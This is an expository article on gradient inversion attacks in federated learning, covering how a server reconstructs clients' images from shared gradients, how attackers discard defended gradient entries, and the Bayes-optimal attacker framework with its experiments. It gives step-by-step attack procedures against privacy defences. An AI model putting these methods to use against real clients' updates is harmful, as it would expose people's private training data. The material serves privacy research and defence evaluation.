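# Discarding the parts of a defence that hamper an attack: gradient reconstruction and the Bayes-optimal attacker

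## How data is reconstructed from gradients, and what discarding means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends a copy of the model to many participants, called clients. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model's parameters, and returns only that change. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round. Hospitals have trained joint models this way, and it has improved predictive keyboards on phones. Keeping the data in place is also more compatible with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, as Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

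Someone who sees the change a client returns can often reconstruct the image or sentence behind it, though people long assumed these changes were safe to share. To prevent reconstruction, many defences tamper with the change before it leaves the client. Some tamper with only part of it, because tampering with everything harms the model. The obvious attack is then to leave the altered part out of the calculation and work from the rest.

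### What a client sends

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss, a number measuring how badly the model predicts the label $y$ from the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. In the simplest protocol, federated SGD, each of $n$ clients sends its gradient $g_i$ and the server takes the step

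$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In federated averaging, the usual baseline according to *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a client takes several such steps on its own and uploads the parameters it ends up with. Most of the attacks below assume the simpler protocol.

A gradient depends on the input, and in some layers the input can be calculated directly from it. In a fully connected layer, output $i$ is $a_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $a_i$ is a row of weights and $b_i$ is a bias. By the chain rule, the gradient for the row of weights equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by $x$. So if the bias entry is 0.2 and the weight entries are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.02, division gives the input exactly, as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting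 Gradients* that this works for any network made of fully connected layers with a bias, provided the relevant derivatives are not all zero. The method recovers only a single input, because for a batch of several the division returns a weighted mixture of them.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, propose deleting the bias terms, which removes the divisor and hardly changed their model's accuracy. Each row of the first layer's weight gradient is still a multiple of the input, though, so for a single image the attacker lacks only a scale factor. In any case, most image networks begin with convolutional layers, where this division isn't possible and the attacker has to search for the input.

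### The server as attacker

The usual attacker in this literature is an honest-but-curious server. Geiping and colleagues allow this server to store each client's update separately and analyse it for any length of time. It may not interfere with training by redesigning the model to make leakage easier or by sending out false parameters. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a malicious server, which does both and gets better reconstructions, but clients can detect the changes fairly easily.

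An honest-but-curious server knows the architecture, the loss function, the current parameters and the client gradient. If the model contains a random component, the server also knows where it is and which distribution it draws from, but not the values the client drew. Much of what follows depends on the server not knowing those values. Cryptographic aggregation can hide individual gradients from the server, though it has drawbacks, and Huang and colleagues note that the server can still attack the sum of the gradients.

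### Matching a guess to the gradient

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the attack that nearly all later ones refine. It reverses training by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the input.

1. The attacker fills an image of the right size with random noise. This is the guess, $x'$.
2. The attacker runs $x'$ through its own copy of the model and computes the gradient, which is the candidate gradient.
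3. The attacker measures the distance between the candidate gradient and the client gradient $g$.
4. The attacker differentiates that distance with respect to the pixels of $x'$, shifts the pixels a little in the direction that shrinks it, and goes back to step 2.

After some hundreds or thousands of rounds the two gradients agree closely, if all goes well, and the guess has turned into the client's image. As a formula:

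$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; D\big(g,\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x',y)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(x').$$

The first term is the matching loss. The second is a regularisation term, in which $\Omega$ penalises guesses that do not look like plausible data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The label $y$ is assumed known because, for a single image, the attacker can usually read it off the gradient of the last layer.

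Zhu and colleagues used no regularisation and set $D$ to the squared Euclidean distance, $\sum_j (g_j - g'_j)^2$, where $g'$ is the candidate gradient. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, and sentences nearly word for word, from networks with random initial weights. The method needs second derivatives, so they had to replace the usual ReLU activations with smooth sigmoids.

Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more realistic networks. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has got, while its direction carries the information about the input, and so they switched to the cosine distance

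$$D(g,g') = 1 - \frac{\langle g, g'\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|},$$

which ignores length altogether. For $\Omega$ they used total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, which is low for natural images and high for static. With these changes they obtained recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152, a network of 152 layers, and recovered several images out of a batch of 100 from the averaged gradient alone. (The choice of distance and regulariser amounts to an assumption about noise and about images, which is the starting point of the Bayesian account.)

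Both distances are computed from sums over gradient entries, and the large entries dominate both. If a defence makes a few large entries vary at random, the optimiser will mostly fit those entries, however clean the rest of the gradient is. But the attacker can leave them out of the sums.

### Judging a reconstruction

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. It equals $10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, and each tenfold reduction in MSE adds 10 decibels. SSIM, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical images. Higher values of either measure indicate more leakage.

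Geiping and colleagues compared their attack with the older Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels square. On a small untrained network, the older attack averaged 46.25 decibels and theirs averaged 18.00. On a trained ResNet, the older attack averaged 6.90 and theirs 13.95. They also noticed that their reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained ResNet, even though the latter scored higher, at 19.83. A gap of a few decibels between two attacks is therefore weak evidence about what a person could recognise.

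The attack success rate is the share of reconstructions whose SSIM reaches a chosen threshold. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, attack 128 images one at a time and call a reconstruction successful if its SSIM is at least 0.5. This cut-off is a convention; a year earlier, the same group had treated an average SSIM below 0.4 as sufficient protection. The success rate and the average SSIM can also move in opposite directions. When the group moved one defence from the second position in a network to the first, the average SSIM rose from 0.23 to 0.30, which suggests more leakage, but the success rate fell from 7.81% (ten images) to 0.78% (one image).

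Most of these experiments give the attacker single images and known labels, which makes the attack easier. Scheliga and colleagues do this on purpose, to find an upper bound on leakage. Attacks are harder under real conditions. Huang and colleagues found that Geiping's attack had also relied on batch-normalisation statistics, averages computed inside the network from the private batch, which clients need not share. Without them the attack no longer produced a recognisable high-resolution image. Guo and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with the square root of batch size and of image resolution. The derivation assumes a strongly convex objective, which deep networks generally lack, but their experiments are consistent with it, and they find that several steps of local training provide fair protection on their own. *SPEAR++* (2025) calls it "poorly understood" when such attacks are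 a realistic threat, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) starts from the same gap between demonstrations and deployments. A success rate of 90% in this literature therefore means that a defence fails under conditions that favour the attacker, and does not predict what a server would recover from a hospital.

### Where defences act

Some defences alter the gradient after the client has computed it. The client can add random noise, set the smallest entries to zero (pruning), or round the values coarsely. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write all such methods as a function applied to the gradient $g$. Adding noise gives $g + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random, and pruning multiplies $g$ entry by entry with a mask of zeros and ones. Soteria, which alters the gradient of a single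 layer, also has this form.

Other defences alter the training images and leave the gradient computed from them unchanged. MixUp trains on blends of several images, InstaHide also flips the signs of pixels at random, and Automatic Transformation Search applies heavy image augmentation.

The remaining defences work inside the model. PRECODE inserts a module that replaces the network's internal features with a random sample. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, was invented to prevent overfitting but also affects reconstruction. The randomness in these defences affects gradient entries beyond the layer where it enters. A random layer in the middle of a network strongly disturbs the gradients of later layers and, through backpropagation, more mildly disturbs those of earlier layers.

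Defences do not always fit neatly into one category. *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) classes Soteria as a change to the architecture because it works from the network's internal representation. Attackers never see that representation, so only Soteria's effect on the gradient entries they receive matters to them.

Some defences protect only part of the gradient because protecting all of it can greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the whole gradient, a variance of $10^{-2}$ stopped their attack, but accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. A defence that confines its damage to one layer, or to a small module near the output, can leave accuracy almost unchanged, but it also leaves most of the gradient as it was.

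### Two ways to ignore a defence

"Ignoring" a defence can mean two quite different things.

An attacker can leave some of the observed entries out of the matching loss. If $S$ is the set of entries worth keeping, the Euclidean version becomes

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{j \in S} \big(g_j - g'_j(x')\big)^2 .$$

Discarding means that the attacker compares gradients only on the entries in $S$. If the defence has not changed those entries, the true input still gives a loss of exactly zero, so it still minimises the attacker's loss. But other inputs may also give zero, because fewer entries now constrain the guess.

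Alternatively, the attacker can match every entry of the gradient with the random component switched off in its own copy of the model. The candidate gradient is $g'(x', r)$, where $r$ stands for the hidden random values. The client drew some particular $r_C$, but the attacker sets $r$ to a neutral value, which with dropout means running the copy with all neurons on. The true input then generally does *not* give a loss of zero. If the client's dropout switched off a neuron, every weight into or out of that neuron has a gradient of zero. The same entries are usually nonzero in the attacker's copy, even for the correct image, so the optimiser will distort the image to push them to zero.

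Leaving the random component on doesn't solve the attacker's problem. Scheliga and colleagues describe both options in the dropout paper. If the attacker draws fresh dropout masks at each step, the candidate gradient keeps changing. Turning dropout off makes it stable, but it then comes from a different network than the one that produced the target gradient.

Discarding removes some of the evidence, while switching off the component keeps all the evidence but misrepresents how it was produced. An attacker can do either without the other. In the attack on PRECODE, for instance, the attacker drops the gradients of certain layers while its own copy of the module keeps sampling.

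### Where the idea comes from

In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used discarding against Soteria by removing the altered layer's gradient and matching the others. They add that the attacker does not need to know which layer was altered, because it can run the attack once for each layer. They attacked PRECODE differently, using the division described above to recover the input from the first layer's gradient.

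Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland generalised this. In 2022 they wrote that the attack on Soteria had inspired them, and in 2023 they credited Balunović and colleagues with showing that "purposefully ignoring specific parts of a defense mechanism" can weaken or remove its effect. They suggested omitting *stochastic* gradients, the entries that PRECODE's sampling makes random.

This differs more from the earlier attack than the credit implies. Balunović and colleagues dropped entries that a defence had tampered with in one known way, in one layer. Scheliga and colleagues dropped entries because they were random, but a random entry can still be informative, because a little noise leaves a gradient value mostly readable. They acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the attacker loses relevant information by omitting these layers, and they report that reconstruction then took more than three times as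 many iterations as on an undefended model.

The paper that dropped Soteria's layer also sets out a theory of the best possible attacker, which never has to discard a gradient entry because it can give each one the correct weight. If discarding still works against some defences, either the correct weight for the discarded entries was zero, or the attacker had no practical way to work it out.

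## The Bayes-optimal attacker

Balunović and colleagues define a defence as the distribution $p(g\mid x)$, called the likelihood, from which a client with input $x$ draws the gradient $g$ that it sends to the server. If the client adds Gaussian noise, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on the true gradient. With DP-SGD, a training method that shortens over-long gradients ("clipping") before adding Gaussian noise, the bell curve is centred on the clipped gradient. A client with no defence always sends the true gradient, so the likelihood puts all its weight on that gradient.

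The attacker has beliefs about the input before seeing any gradient, for instance that photographs are more probable than static. These beliefs form the prior, $p(x)$. An attack is any function $f$ that takes a gradient and returns an input. Gradient matching is an attack, and so is a function that ignores the gradient and always returns the same grey square. The Bayes-optimal attacker uses the function that does best on average.

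### Deriving the optimal attack

That depends on what counts as success. Balunović and colleagues mostly use an all-or-nothing rule: the attacker succeeds if the reconstruction lies within a distance $\delta$ of the original and fails otherwise. The risk of an attack is its probability of failing, averaged over inputs and over the defence's randomness. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't,

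$$
\begin{aligned}
R(f) &= \mathbb{E}_{x,g}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\|x-f(g)\|_2>\delta\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid g}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\|x-f(g)\|_2>\delta\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{g}\int p(x\mid g)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\|x-f(g)\|_2>\delta\big]\,dx \\
&= 1-\mathbb{E}_{g}\int_{B(f(g),\,\delta)} p(x\mid g)\,dx .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line only changes the order of averaging, so that the inner average is over the inputs that could have produced a given gradient and the outer average is over gradients. The third line writes the inner average as an integral over the posterior $p(x\mid g)$, which is what the attacker should believe about the input after seeing $g$. In the last line, $B(f(g),\delta)$ is the ball of radius $\delta$ around the attacker's answer, and the probability outside the ball is one minus the probability inside it.

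The attacker can choose an answer for each gradient separately, so minimising the risk means maximising that last integral for whichever gradient actually arrived. Bayes' rule turns the posterior into quantities the attacker can hope to write down:

$$
f^*(g)=\arg\max_{x_0}\int_{B(x_0,\delta)}p(x\mid g)\,dx=\arg\max_{x_0}\int_{B(x_0,\delta)}p(g\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx .
$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(g)$, is the same for every $x_0$, so it does not affect which $x_0$ is best. The optimal attacker therefore finds the ball containing the most probability and returns its centre.

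The attacker's best answer can depend on the radius $\delta$. For example, a one-dimensional posterior might have 90% of its probability spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% in a spike of width 0.01 near 2. With $\delta=0.005$ the attacker should choose the centre of the spike, because a ball there contains 10% of the probability and a ball in the broad region contains at most 0.9%. With $\delta=0.25$ the attacker should choose a point in the broad region, where a ball can contain 45% of the probability, compared with 10% at the spike.

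Balunović and colleagues add that as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the optimal answer tends to the single most probable input. This textbook claim isn't true in general. In *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, Bassett and Deride (2016) construct a smooth-looking posterior with its one highest point at 0 and infinitely many flat-topped bumps further out, each narrower and slightly taller than the last. However small the ball, it holds more probability when placed on some bump than on the sharp peak at 0. They also prove that the claim does hold if, for some height, the region where the posterior exceeds that height is bounded and has an interior. Pixel values between 0 and 1 guarantee that the region is bounded, so for noisy gradients of images the exception is mostly of theoretical interest.

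### What the attacker knows

The formula uses both $p(x)$ and $p(g\mid x)$, and the framework assumes that the attacker knows both. Balunović and colleagues reject assuming a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the client uses, because a defence that only stops such an attacker relies on "security through obscurity". Cryptographers have long judged ciphers the same way, by assuming that the enemy knows how the cipher works.

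An honest-but-curious server roughly fits this description, since it knows the defence but not the random values the client drew. The assumption about the prior is much stronger, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. It makes sense as a worst case, but any practical attack has to replace $p(x)$ with something cruder.

### From the formula to an algorithm

An attacker with a short list of candidates can easily calculate the Bayes-optimal guess exactly. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, study an attacker who knows every training record except one and has narrowed that one down to, say, ten possibilities. The model's owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the parameters before releasing them. The attacker trains one model per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest value of $\log p(x)-\|\tilde\theta-\theta_x\|^2/2\sigma^2$,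 where $p(x)$ is the prior probability of candidate $x$, $\tilde\theta$ is the released model and $\theta_x$ is the model trained with $x$. If all ten are equally likely beforehand, the attacker picks the candidate whose model is closest to the released one.

An attacker with no such list faces an integral over a ball in thousands of dimensions, for every possible centre. Balunović and colleagues get around the integral by replacing the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. With $V$ for the volume of the ball, Jensen's inequality gives

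$$
\log\frac1V\int_{B(x_0,\delta)}p(g\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx\;\ge\;\frac1V\int_{B(x_0,\delta)}\big(\log p(g\mid x)+\log p(x)\big)\,dx ,
$$

and the attacker maximises the right-hand side. (They print the constant as $1/\delta^d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. The ball's volume also includes a factor that depends on $d$, but a constant doesn't change which image comes out on top.)

The right-hand side is only a lower bound, and its maximum can be in a different place. Suppose $p(g\mid x)\,p(x)$ equals 1 in half of ball A and 0.0001 in the other half, and equals 0.3 throughout ball B. Ball A has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.30, so the optimal attacker chooses it. The average of the logarithms is $-4.6$ for A and $-1.2$ for B, so the approximate attacker chooses B. An improbable region in a ball greatly lowers its average logarithm. With an undefended gradient the approximation fails, because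 nearly every point in every ball has a likelihood of zero, and the attacker has to assume noise that was not there.

The remaining integral is an ordinary average, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. The complete attack goes like this:

1. The attacker starts from a random image.
2. It samples $k$ points uniformly from the ball of radius $\delta$ around the current image.
3. It computes a candidate gradient at each point, and from that $\log p(g\mid x_i)+\log p(x_i)$.
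4. It averages the $k$ values, shifts the image a little in the direction that raises the average, and returns to step 2.

Each sample requires another forward and backward pass through the network, but using few samples makes the estimate noisy. In a test on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, with $\delta=9$, Balunović and colleagues found that more samples brought the image closer to the original in fewer steps. Their main experiments nevertheless use $k=1$. In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so a single sample lies almost exactly $\delta$ from the current image. At $k=1$, the attack is therefore ordinary gradient matching with a random perturbation of the image at every step.

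The attack uses total variation as its prior, following Geiping and colleagues. Total variation was never meant as a probability, and treating it as one makes a blank image the most likely. To compensate, the attack puts an extra weight $\beta$ on the prior term, tuned by experiment.

### Earlier attacks as special cases

The framework also shows which noise each older matching loss would be right for. If the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, then for a guess $x'$ with candidate gradient $g'$

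$$
\log p(g\mid x')=\sum_j \log\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-(g_j-g'_j)^2/2\sigma^2}= C-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(g_j-g'_j)^2 ,
$$

where $C$ does not depend on the guess. Assume a uniform prior, under which every image is equally likely, and evaluate the objective only at the centre of the ball. Maximising it is now the same as minimising the squared Euclidean distance, and this is the attack of Zhu and colleagues. The value of $\sigma$ makes no difference to the answer.

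The noise variance affects the optimal reconstruction whenever the prior is not uniform. Multiplying the log posterior by $-2\sigma^2$ gives the objective $\sum_j(g_j-g'_j)^2-2\sigma^2\log p(x')$. The regularisation strength, which attackers usually tune by trial and error, should therefore grow in proportion to the noise variance, so that an attacker with a noisier gradient relies more on what images generally look like.

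Laplacian noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, with a density proportional to $e^{-|g_j-g'_j|/b}$ for a scale $b$. The same calculation gives the sum of absolute differences, or L1 distance. GradInversion, the attack in *See through Gradients* (2021), recovers images from batches of 8 to 48 by combining Euclidean matching with several penalties on implausible images.

| Attack | Noise for which the matching loss is correct | What it assumes about images |
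|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Gaussian | All equally likely |
| L1 matching | Laplacian | Depends on the regulariser |
| Geiping and colleagues | Noise that affects only the gradient's direction | Low total variation |
| GradInversion | Gaussian | Low total variation, small pixel values, typical internal network statistics |

The cosine entry needs a correction. Balunović and colleagues print the corresponding log-likelihood as a constant *minus* the cosine similarity between $g$ and $g'$. An attacker who maximised that would search for the image whose gradient points as directly as possible away from the observed one. Geiping and colleagues minimise one minus the cosine similarity, so the log-likelihood must be

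$$
\log p(g\mid x') = C+\kappa\,\frac{\langle g,g'\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|},\qquad \kappa>0 .
$$

The wrong sign looks like a typo, since the cosine attack works well enough in their experiments. They are right that this likelihood needs gradients of limited length, which clipping provides. The formula gives a gradient the same density whatever its length, and such a density can't integrate to one over an unlimited range of lengths. Geiping and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation of cosine matching. If you scale both gradients to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is two minus twice their cosine similarity. Cosine matching is therefore Euclidean matching under the assumption that a gradient's length carries no information about the input.

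None of the older attacks started from an assumption about noise, and Zhu and colleagues developed theirs on noise-free gradients. Without noise, the Euclidean, L1 and cosine losses are all zero at the true input, and the choice between them mainly affects how easily an optimiser reaches that minimum. For example, the older Euclidean attack's 28-decibel lead over the cosine attack on a small untrained network has nothing to do with likelihoods. An attacker can use the Bayesian reading to choose a loss once a defence has added noise, but it gives little guidance on which loss is easiest to minimise.

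### Random pruning as a two-part mixture

Some defences call for a loss that nobody had used before. Suppose the client sets each gradient entry to zero with probability one half, and then adds Gaussian noise to every entry, including the ones it has just set to zero. The attacker can't see which entries the client kept. An observed value $g_j$ is either the true entry plus noise or zero plus noise, and the likelihood has to allow for both:

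$$
p(g_j\mid x')=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(g_j;\,g'_j,\sigma^2)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(g_j;\,0,\sigma^2),
$$

where $\mathcal N(g_j;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height at $g_j$ of a bell curve centred on $\mu$. The attacker has averaged over the hidden choice instead of guessing it, which is called marginalising. For a gradient with a million entries there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns of pruning. But because the client treats each entry independently, the attacker can average entry by entry and multiply the results, which costs hardly more than ordinary matching.

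Differentiating the logarithm shows how hard each entry pulls on the guess:

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial g'_j}\log p(g_j\mid x')=w_j\,\frac{g_j-g'_j}{\sigma^2},\qquad
w_j=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{(g_j-g'_j)^2-g_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)} .
$$

The fraction $(g_j-g'_j)/\sigma^2$ is the pull in a plain Euclidean attack. The factor $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the client kept the entry, given the observed value and the current guess.

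With $\sigma=0.1$ and a candidate value of 0.8, an observation of 0.05 gives an exponent of $(0.5625-0.0025)/0.02=28$ and a weight of about $7\times10^{-13}$. The client almost certainly pruned this entry, so the attacker effectively ignores it. An observation of 0.75 gives an exponent of $-28$, and the entry counts in full. An observation of 0.4 is halfway between 0 (pruned) and 0.8 (kept) and gets a weight of one half. The weight rises abruptly around this point, from 0.0003 at 0.3 to 0.9997 at 0.5.

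A Euclidean attacker gives every entry full weight, so it would lower the candidate value from 0.8 towards zero to match the observed 0.05. This would worsen a guess that may have been good.

For small entries, pruning and not pruning lead to nearly the same observation, so the attacker can't tell whether the client kept the entry, and the distinction hardly matters. For example, if the candidate value and the observed value are both 0.05, the weight is 0.53.

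These weights are only as good as the current guess, which starts out random. Suppose the client kept an entry and the attacker observes 0.75, but the candidate value is still $-0.8$. The formula then gives a weight of practically zero. Noise of 0.75 on top of a pruned entry is very unlikely, but noise of 1.55 on top of the candidate value is even less likely, so the attacker attributes the observation to pruning. The informative entry then has almost no influence on the guess, and only the other entries can move it away from this position. The likelihood can therefore be harder to optimise than a cruder loss, even though it is exact.

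Differentially private training leads to the same kind of formula. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) analyses a version of DP-SGD in which each training step includes a given record with a fixed probability. An attacker who knows all the other records can subtract their contribution, leaving either the target's gradient plus noise or noise alone. In this case, the weight applies to a whole step instead of a single entry.

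### An experiment with known likelihoods

To test how much the correct likelihood helps an attack, Balunović and colleagues chose four defences for which they could write it down: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.1, and each of these after random pruning of half the entries. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and attacked 100 images one at a time, before training and after 500 training steps. They compared the Bayes attack with Euclidean, L1 and cosine matching, all using the total-variation prior.

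The results were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$, so each attack had its own search, with 540 combinations for the Bayes attack and 480 for each of the others. The range for $\beta$ came from a preliminary search for the value with the highest PSNR. A real attacker couldn't run that preliminary search without the original images, but every attack had this advantage.

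With pruning, the correct likelihood made a large difference. On the untrained CIFAR-10 network defended by pruning and Gaussian noise, the Bayes attack reached 20.73 decibels, cosine matching 18.73, Euclidean matching 16.60 and L1 matching 16.20. The gap of about 4 decibels to the Euclidean attack corresponds to a squared error roughly 2.6 times as large. The MNIST figures, in decibels, have the same pattern:

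| Defence | Bayes, untrained | Euclidean, untrained | Cosine, untrained | Bayes, step 500 | Euclidean, step 500 | Cosine, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 19.63 | 19.95 | 19.70 | 16.06 | 16.18 | 15.39 |
| Laplacian | 19.48 | 18.86 | 18.64 | 15.95 | 15.47 | 15.14 |
| Pruning + Gaussian | 18.40 | 14.44 | 16.72 | 16.42 | 13.15 | 14.47 |
| Pruning + Laplacian | 18.27 | 14.01 | 15.21 | 16.52 | 13.60 | 14.57 |

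Cosine matching probably works better than Euclidean matching on pruned gradients because pruning halves every entry on average. The halving draws a Euclidean attacker to images whose gradients are too short, but it doesn't affect cosine matching, which compares only the gradients' directions.

Without pruning, the attacks perform similarly. Under Gaussian noise, the Bayes and Euclidean attacks optimise the same quantity up to a constant, and on the untrained CIFAR-10 network they scored 21.86 and 21.81. Under plain Laplacian noise, the L1 attack matched or beat the Bayes attack. This is consistent with the theory, because the Laplacian log-likelihood is the L1 distance up to a constant, so the two attacks differ only in how they search. For instance, the L1 attack could weight the network's layers differently, while the Bayes attack could not. Balunović (2022) writes in *The Optimal Privacy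 Attack on Federated Learning*, a blog post about the work, that the Bayes attack beats the others in every case except Gaussian noise. When the L1 attack is included, Laplacian noise is also an exception, again because the two attacks optimise the same quantity.

Assuming the wrong shape for the noise harms the attack little by comparison. Using Euclidean matching against Laplacian noise reduced reconstruction quality by 0.85 decibels on the untrained CIFAR-10 network and by 0.5 to 0.6 decibels on MNIST. Most of the benefit of a correct likelihood in this experiment comes from knowing that some entries contain no signal.

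Small differences in these figures are not very reliable. After 500 steps on MNIST, the Bayes attack did better against pruning plus noise (16.42 and 16.52) than against the same noise without pruning (16.06 and 15.95). Pruning could not help an optimal attacker, because an attacker with an unpruned noisy gradient could reproduce the effect of pruning by replacing a random half of the entries with fresh noise. Approximation, tuning and chance can evidently shift a score by half a decibel, but they don't explain gaps of three or four.

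The optimal attack maximises the chance of reconstructing the input to within $\delta$, but the experiment reports average PSNR. If the attacker wanted the lowest mean squared error, the best answer would be the average of all possible inputs weighted by their posterior probability, which can be a blur that resembles none of them. An attack is Bayes-optimal only for a particular measure of error, and the experiment approximates the attack that is optimal for one measure but scores it on another.

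Gaussian noise with a variance of $10^{-2}$ (a standard deviation of 0.1) stopped the attack of Zhu and colleagues, but here a Euclidean attack reached nearly 22 decibels against the same amount of noise. Both attacks used the same matching loss, though the later one also had a prior and a carefully tuned optimiser. The comparison is loose because the networks differ.

### What a better prior is worth

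The experiment on images could use the correct likelihood but had to approximate the prior with total variation. To test the attack with both correct, Balunović and colleagues built an artificial problem. The inputs are lists of 20 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, so the prior is known exactly. A fixed random matrix determines the labels, and the client adds Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.1 to the gradient of a two-layer network. They ran four versions of the attack, pairing a Gaussian or Laplacian prior with a Gaussian or Laplacian likelihood. Over 200 steps, the version with the correct pair, a Gaussian prior and a Laplacian likelihood, came markedly closer to the original input than the other three. This is the clearest confirmation of the theory, but the problem is much easier than reconstructing a photograph.

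Even a trivial improvement to the prior helps on real images. Adding a penalty for pixel values outside the permitted range improved Euclidean matching on the trained MNIST network against all four defences, by 0.12 decibels under Gaussian noise and by about 0.5 decibels under each kind of pruning.

*GI-PIP* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces guesswork with a small set of real images, such as a server might hold to check its model. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on these images. The autoencoder reproduces familiar-looking patches well and odd ones badly, so its error can be used to penalise implausible guesses. On undefended CIFAR-10 gradients, adding this penalty to cosine matching and total variation gave 25.49 decibels, against 22.88 for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. The lead grew to 3.6 decibels for batches of eight images, where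 the gradient constrains each image less.

The gain can be far larger if the attacker already has a list of candidate records. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) compares gradient matching with an attack that is given 2, 8 or 128 possible records, one of which is the target. The attack with the list succeeded about ten times as often. Few real servers would have such a list, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of prior knowledge than to a prediction of how well real attacks would do.

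A prior fitted to the wrong data is much less useful. Sun and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pictures of five kinds of animal, and their attack reached 18.62 decibels on other pictures of the same kinds. It reached only 13.12 on pictures of trucks, though trucks may also be harder to reconstruct for other reasons. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator as the prior against DP-SGD, and likewise finds that the attacker's success depends strongly on how closely the generator's training images resemble the target.

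## When leaving evidence out helps and when it hurts

A Bayes-optimal attacker never does better by discarding part of a gradient, but real attackers sometimes do much better this way because their matching losses don't correctly account for how noisy each part is.

### Why an ideal attacker never gains

Write $g_S$ for the entries an attacker keeps and $g_T$ for the entries it discards. The proof takes two lines:

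1. Any attack $f(g_S)$ on the kept entries is also an attack on the whole gradient, because the function $h(g_S,g_T)=f(g_S)$ gives the same answers and has the same risk.
2. The best attack on the whole gradient is at least as good as this $h$, and therefore at least as good as $f$.

Nothing here depends on the noise, the prior or the measure of error.

The matching result in information theory is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information $I(x;g)$ measures how much, on average, seeing $g$ reduces uncertainty about $x$. No processing of $g$ can increase it, and dropping entries is a kind of processing. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact cost of dropping them:

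$$I(x;g)=I(x;g_S)+I(x;g_T\mid g_S).$$

The last term is what the discarded entries would add once the attacker has used the kept ones. It can be zero even when the discarded entries are very informative on their own. For instance, if a client sent every entry twice, the attacker could drop the second copy without losing any information.

Mutual information is an average and doesn't directly give an attacker's chance of success. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, propose a worst-case measure called Bayes' capacity, the largest factor by which an observation can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. They found that it predicts reconstruction better than the usual differential privacy parameters do. Discarding evidence can't raise Bayes' capacity either, since the two-line proof holds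 for every prior.

### Why a real attacker can gain

The proof compares the best attack on the whole gradient with the best attack on part of it. Euclidean matching is the best attack only if every entry is equally noisy. Otherwise, it gives the noisiest entries too much weight. Scheliga and colleagues observed that the gradients of PRECODE's random layers were almost ten times as large as those of the other layers.

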